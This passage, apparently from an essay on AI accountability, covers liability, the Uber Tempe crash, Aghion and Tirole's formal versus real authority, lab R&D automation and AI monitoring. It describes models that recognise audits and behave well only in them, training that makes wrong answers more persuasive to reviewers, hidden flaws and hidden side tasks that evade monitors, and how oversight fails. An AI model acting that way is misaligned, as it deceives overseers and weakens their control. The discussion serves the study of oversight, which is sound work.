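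Claimants sued for damages in 2015. The state fought the case until 2022, when it settled for $20 million after Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could seek money from the state for such violations of their constitutional rights. Until that ruling, officials could reasonably have expected that the state would never have to pay.

### When paying afterwards is enough

Compensation helps the person who was harmed, and the prospect of paying it gives organisations a reason to be careful. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies when that incentive needs to be supplemented by rules imposed in advance. Liability works well if the people who create a risk know more about it than a regulator does, can pay for all the harm they cause, and are likely to face a lawsuit. Shavell adds that liability tends to have lower administrative costs, because courts have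 work to do only after something goes wrong.

A simplified formula shows how the conditions fit together:

> Expected payment = chance of causing harm × chance of a successful claim × the harm or the organisation's assets, whichever is smaller

An organisation that cares only about money will take a precaution if it lowers this figure by more than the precaution costs.

A bank that uses an AI model to decide on loans meets the first condition fairly well. It knows its model and its customers better than a regulator does, although it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It also has enough capital to compensate them.

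The third condition is the least likely to hold. People who are refused credit seldom know whether the model made a mistake, and their losses may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Suppose a $3 million test would prevent a fault that would lead the bank to wrongly refuse 10,000 people, costing each of them $2,000, or $20 million in total. If one in ten wins compensation, the bank expects to pay $2 million, so it saves money by skipping the test. If half of them do, it expects to pay $10 million and will run the test. Sanctions after the event can therefore be enough for a credit model if refused applicants get specific reasons and can sue as a group, and if a regulator audits the bank's refusals.

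A developer whose system could cause a catastrophe meets these conditions much less well. It probably knows more than any regulator about how its model behaves, which is an argument for liability, but neither can say how likely the catastrophe is.

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent a disaster whose damages exceed what it can pay. Suppose a $500 million precaution would lower the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in a thousand. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society. But a company that can pay at most $100 billion would save only $100 million in expected damages, so it won't take the precaution even if it is certain to lose in court. Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available to victims, though no insurer could cover a trillion dollars.

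A lawsuit isn't certain either. If criminals used the system to cause the disaster, or thousands of copies were running at different companies, victims might struggle to prove whose fault it was. In the worst cases there may be no working courts to hear them.

Approval before release and limits on what the system may do are therefore necessary for such a developer. Liability is still useful for its smaller accidents. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts award extra damages when a small accident reveals a risk of harm too large to compensate, so that the company pays while it still can. The proposal is sensible, but it works only if a small accident happens first.

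*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) supports combining liability with regulation. In the model, regulators set imperfect rules because they know too little about the risk, and liability is too weak because some injurers escape a lawsuit or can't pay in full. Neither is always better than the other, and using both is generally better than using either alone.

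Robodebt shows that this reasoning can be incomplete when the injurer is a government. The Australian government was sued and could pay, but the money came from taxpayers, and the people who had kept the scheme going didn't have to contribute. Fining an agency may do little to make its officials careful unless the fine comes out of a budget they care about or they are held accountable for their own part in the harm.

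### The person nearest the machine

Sanctions on individuals tend to fall on the person in the "moral crumple zone". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish took the phrase from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame likewise protects the technology and the company behind it.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake, but she was looking down for much of the few minutes before the crash. Investigators concluded that she had been watching a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said she had only been listening to it.

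The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software calculated that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for a second because Uber wanted to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking system.

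The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly, and for doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. No one else faced criminal charges.

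Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was her whole job and she could have braked. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, as Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier, and Uber had designed a job that relied on her watching one alone at night. The criminal law dealt only with her mistake, even though the company's decisions had made such a mistake likely and deadly.

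An office reviewer usually has less control than Vasquez, who had a brake pedal and could see the road. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, gives the example of content moderators at social networks. Software removes some posts automatically and chooses which others the moderators see. The company gives them strict instructions and pushes them to work faster. Clyde objects that such reviewers take on responsibility for decisions they have no power over, and wants the executives and engineers who designed the process to answer for it.

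He is right about where most of the responsibility lies, but a caseworker who has the time, information and authority to decide should still answer for approving a refusal without reading it. If she lacks them, her manager should answer for what she misses.

The benefits agency can test whether a caseworker is at fault for missing an error. Before disciplining her, it gives the same claim to five colleagues, mixed in with their ordinary work and under the same time limit. If four of them miss the error too, disciplining her won't prevent the next one, and the agency should change the conditions of the review. The agency could also let caseworkers mark a decision "not properly checked" without penalty. The decision would then count as the manager's, and he would have to find more time for it or sign it himself.

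Under a rule like this, Vasquez would still have had to answer for looking away from the road, but so would the Uber managers who removed the second operator, because they left nobody else in the car to notice.

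## Adjusting control when the AI outperforms its reviewers

An organisation can fairly hold a caseworker accountable for approving a wrong decision only if she had some way to tell that it was wrong. As AI systems improve, reviewers lose that ability in some kinds of work but not others. The organisation therefore has to reconsider its controls when the system improves, even if the stakes and the law stay the same.

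### Who is better, and at what

Sometimes the reviewer is more accurate than the system. The benefits agency's first system might get one claim in five wrong, while an experienced caseworker gets one in ten wrong. Requiring her approval then corrects errors, and the main limit is how many claims she has time to review.

The AI and its reviewer often make different mistakes. Suppose the system never adds up payslips wrongly but sometimes mistakes a family loan for income. The caseworker catches that mistake but sometimes gets the arithmetic wrong. She should correct the income figure and let the system recalculate the award, because she might introduce a new error by recalculating it herself.

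Control is hard to design when a system is better than its reviewer and does work she can't easily check. Requiring her approval can still slow the process down or record who approved the decision, but it catches few errors. Suppose a caseworker reviews claims that each have only two possible answers. She is right 90% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If the system is right 80% of the time, she is right in 69% of their disagreements. If it is right 99% of the time, she is right in only one disagreement in twelve, although her own accuracy hasn't changed. She can improve on these rates only if she can tell which disagreements she is more likely to be right about.

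A system can outperform its reviewers and still produce work that is easy to check. A proof may take mathematicians years to find, but once it is written in a formal language, where each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, a program can check every step regardless of how the proof was found. A person still has to confirm that the theorem is the one she wanted. Human approval therefore keeps most of its value for such proofs, however good the system gets.

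A policy forecast is about as hard to check as to make. Suppose an AI system predicts that raising housing benefit by 5% would prevent 3,000 evictions over five years. An official checking this would have to make her own forecast, with the same uncertainty about rents and jobs. Waiting five years would only partly help, because nobody can observe how many evictions there would have been without the benefit increase.

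Reviewers can check most work only in part. Software tests reveal the failures that someone thought to test for, but a subtle flaw in a program can take longer to find than the program took to write. Training can also make errors harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model on human approval made its wrong answers more convincing to reviewers who were short of time, without making the model better at the tasks.

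### Formal and real authority

A superior can lose control in this way while keeping every formal right. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In their model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one, and his superior can overrule him. Each learns either everything about the projects or nothing. The superior learns everything with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*.

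If the superior is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal, because any project she picked blindly could be worse. So the subordinate in effect decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose the AI system now also proposes 20 changes a month to the benefits agency's rules, and a manager must approve each one. The system is informed about 95% of them.

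| Chance the manager is informed (*E*) | Manager decides | System in effect decides | Neither is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 85.5% | 4.5% |

When the manager understands 18 of the month's 20 proposals, the system in effect decides about two. When she understands only two, it in effect decides about 17, even though the agency's organisation chart has not changed.

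How much this costs her depends on how closely the system's aims match hers. Aghion and Tirole measure the match with a parameter, *α*, which is the share of her best possible result that she gets on average when the subordinate has his way. If that best result is worth *B*:

> Her expected result = *E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − the cost of investigating

If *α* is 0.9, a fall in *E* from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces her expected result, before the cost of investigating, from about 99% of *B* to 87%. If *α* is 0.5, the same fall in *E* reduces her expected result from 95% to 53%. She can therefore tolerate losing real authority when the system's goals roughly match hers, but she loses a great deal when they don't.

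In this model, even a sensible reviewer has reason to stop checking as the system improves. Becoming informed about a proposal gains her (1 − *αe*)*B* on average. With *α* at 0.9, that is 55% of *B* if the system is informed half the time, but only 14.5% if it is informed 95% of the time. If each investigation takes her as long as before, she will do fewer of them. This happens even without automation bias, and training her to resist that bias won't change the incentive.

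When some options would do harm, an uninformed superior can still refuse to approve anything until her subordinate has ruled those options out. This works if the subordinate's information is what Aghion and Tirole call hard, which the superior can verify at once, rather than soft, which amounts to a suggestion. For example, the manager may be unable to judge whether a new rule is the best one, but she can insist that the system rerun last year's claims under that rule and list everyone who would lose money.

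### Where the model fits AI

Aghion and Tirole's model describes overload well. In it, a heavy workload and urgent decisions are among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and AI systems bring both.

The model's account of the benefits of delegation fits AI less well. In the model, a superior may gain by giving up the right to overrule a subordinate, because a subordinate who expects to get his way tries harder to learn about the options. An AI system doesn't research a claim less thoroughly because a manager may reject the result. So one of the main reasons for companies to give their divisions formal authority hardly applies to software.

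Aghion and Tirole also assume that a subordinate who knows nothing admits it. Language models sometimes give a confident answer anyway, so the manager may approve a proposal that neither she nor the system understood. They also take *α* as given, but nobody knows its value for an AI system. People usually estimate it by looking at what the system does, which is hardest in work they can't check.

They contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes. In these models, more checking reliably improves behaviour. Some rules for an AI agent are also clear beforehand. A supervisor who can't follow an agent's research can still see that it has used a password it wasn't given, so she can enforce limits even when she can no longer judge the work.

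### AI research inside the laboratories

AI companies are now testing these ideas on their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs, using a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, or "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

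OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still choose what the company researches and which findings it follows up, and have the final say on scaling, pausing or releasing a system. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, but very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which benefit from appearing advanced and in control. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. OpenAI had an AI classifier decide which agent tasks had succeeded, and left out the uncertain ones.

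An outside study supports part of this account, though it did not set out to verify the 26%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 11 weeks with internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. It found that people remain in control and use AI mostly as an assistant, but it saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

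People at these companies hold the formal authority, but how much real authority they have probably depends on the level of the decision. A research director choosing between safety and coding work needs to know what the company wants, and no agent knows that better than the director does. But a researcher deciding which of 50 experiments to follow up may know only what is in an agent's summary, in which case she can't choose to pursue an odd result that the summary leaves out.

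Some evidence suggests that researchers still know enough to steer the AI. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, though an intervention could mean correcting a serious mistake or just supplying a file name. There is also evidence that reviewers are overloaded. Human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company in that position can review less carefully, let software do more of the reviewing, or slow the agents down, which competition makes the least attractive option.

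All of this can happen before research is fully autonomous. METR criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report partly because its argument left out the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before fully automating it. For the same reason, a company that waits until AL5 to change its controls will probably act too late.

### Why accountability weakens too

When reviewers can't check a system's work, audits and courts can't fully replace them, because auditors and judges have some of the same difficulty. Auditors can rework a sample of housing awards by hand because they know the right answers, but with a policy forecast they can only examine the method or wait for results that may never settle the matter. A tribunal that doesn't understand a decision may accept whichever expert or AI sounds more convincing.

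Tests also become less reliable, because some models can recognise them. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of real tasks but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. Auditors would see it break the rule in only 0.2% of tests. Completing 299 tests without a failure normally rules out a failure rate of 1%, but this model would pass such an audit about 55% of the time. If it couldn't recognise tests, it would pass less than 1% of the time. Auditors can reduce the problem by examining records of real work instead of staged tasks.

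Those records have to be readable. Companies monitor agents partly by reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. It also acknowledges that "more capable systems can become harder to monitor". A monitor that checks the agent's actions doesn't depend on the reasoning, but it may spot a harmful plan only once the agent has started to carry it out.

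The public also sees less than the evaluators do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but he thought publishing a road map for faster progress would add to the very risks METR is worried about (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He may be right, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. METR read both versions of an August risk report and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

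*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track both how much of their research AI does and whether oversight keeps pace with it. The second measure is more useful for deciding on controls, because a company where AI leads 60% of the work and people understand nearly all of it may be in a better position than one where AI leads 20% and nobody reads the results.

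### AI that helps the reviewer

The obvious response is to give reviewers their own AI help, which would raise *E* without requiring them to know more. Recent studies suggest this works, within limits.

What an AI assistant shows reviewers can affect how much they rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked whether statements in AI outputs were true, and an AI assistant made them more accurate. But they relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the search results and evidence it had found. This matches the difference between hard information, such as a source the reviewer can read for herself, and soft information, such as a verdict that is only a suggestion.

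Another approach is to have AI systems debate each other. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that people did about 10% better at judging disputed factual claims after two AI systems had argued opposite sides than after consulting a single AI adviser. These claims had known answers, though, and a debate may help less where both sides lack evidence.

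The helper also has to be capable enough relative to the AI it checks. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) had weaker models supervise stronger ones in several games. It estimated success rates for a skill gap at which the better of two chess players would score about ten points out of eleven. The weaker side would succeed in about 52% of debates, but would catch a flaw deliberately hidden in code in only about 10% of attempts. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes experiments in which one model watched another for signs that it was pursuing a second task. How well the monitor detected this also depended on its strength relative to the agent.

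These were mostly controlled tests, but Anthropic already depends on AI monitors. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. Software screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person (Mint). The flagged records are one or two in every thousand, so people see at most about one record in a million through this channel.

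That may be enough if the monitors rarely miss anything, but the published figures show only how often the monitors block actions, not what share of forbidden actions they catch. Anthropic could estimate that share by planting forbidden actions and by having people read some records that no monitor flagged. It should also be wary of using closely related models to do the work and to monitor it, because models trained on similar data may overlook the same fault.

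### How far to delegate

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) takes the most cautious position. It defines "fully autonomous" agents as those that can write and run their own code without human constraints. It argues that the risks to people's safety, privacy and security grow as people cede more control, and that developers should build only agents that people still partly control. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems.

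That example supports the argument, but it also shows that human control requires a second source to consult, which the officers had. In their 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop helps only "if the human can independently see into the loop". They want developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help people catch up on what an agent is doing. If those measures fail, people may have much less control over a semi-autonomous agent than the label implies. A ban on the extreme case also doesn't settle how tightly to restrict agents that already write and run code within limits.

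A middle position is to delegate decisions to the AI while people control its goals and permissions and can revoke the delegation. OpenAI's account of its own research comes close to this. Aghion and Tirole analyse a version called "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior may evaluate the result and stop the activity. Stopping is costly, so the superior does it only when the loss is substantial.

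The power to revoke an AI's authority becomes less effective as the cost of stopping the AI rises. Suppose the benefits agency can return to manual decisions for $200,000. A manager who considers only cost will tolerate faults that do up to $200,000 of harm. If the agency lets its caseworkers go and the cost rises to $2 million, she will tolerate up to $2 million of harm, even though the legal power to revoke hasn't changed.

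By contrast, some writers would delegate decisions wherever the system is measurably better. Lobel proposes a right to an automated decision, and Coglianese and Lai reach a milder version of this view by comparing AI with the officials who decide now. The case for delegating is strong for finding defective pipes, where keeping a human decision leads to more mistakes and brings no benefit.

But people can best measure whether an AI outperforms its reviewers when the work is easy to verify. METR warns that the index behind its estimate of Anthropic's progress covers such tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. A system that beats officials on 10,000 claims with known answers won't necessarily make better housing policy. Someone who follows the rule strictly would let the AI decide the claims and leave policy to officials, which is close to the middle position.

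The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people can keep the power to revoke usable. Those who doubt it have reason to prefer tighter limits from the start, because loosening a limit later is easier than recovering lost staff and skills. The middle position still seems the most defensible for now, provided someone regularly tests whether the organisation could take a decision back.

### When formal rights outlast influence

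*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar worry to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, people could keep their votes, shares and legal rights but lose much of their power to make institutions respond. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies, for example, would have less to fear from a strike. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, because firms and states that keep people involved may fall behind those that don't. Losses of influence in one area can also speed up losses in another, as when companies use their wealth to shape politics.

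There are good replies to the concern that people will lose influence as AI takes over their work. People could use their own AI systems to monitor governments and companies, which would leave voters better informed than they are today. Many people already have influence without doing economically necessary work. Pensioners, for instance, defend their benefits very effectively at elections. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed superior can always overrule a subordinate, so a formal right is still worth something even if people seldom use it.

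Each reply is incomplete. Personal AI advisers help only if they are loyal and reliable, and the best-funded interests will have better ones. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and so have a reason to protect pensions. A right to overrule is worth less if using it would mean giving up a service that everyone depends on.

Nobody has shown that societies are on this path, and the argument's long chain of effects is hard to test. Small shifts are easier to observe. Anthropic found in its research on agents that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Users may have been gradually giving the agent more autonomy. They could still take it back, but few of them would have chosen to double it all at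 once.

The benefits agency can look for the same drift in its own approvals. Before the manager sees each month's 20 proposals, she could write down what she would change about the rules and why. If her list is usually empty over a year, the system is setting the agency's policy, even though she approves it. Once a year, the agency could also run for a week without the system. If it can't get through that week, it has little practical ability to use its right to switch the system off.
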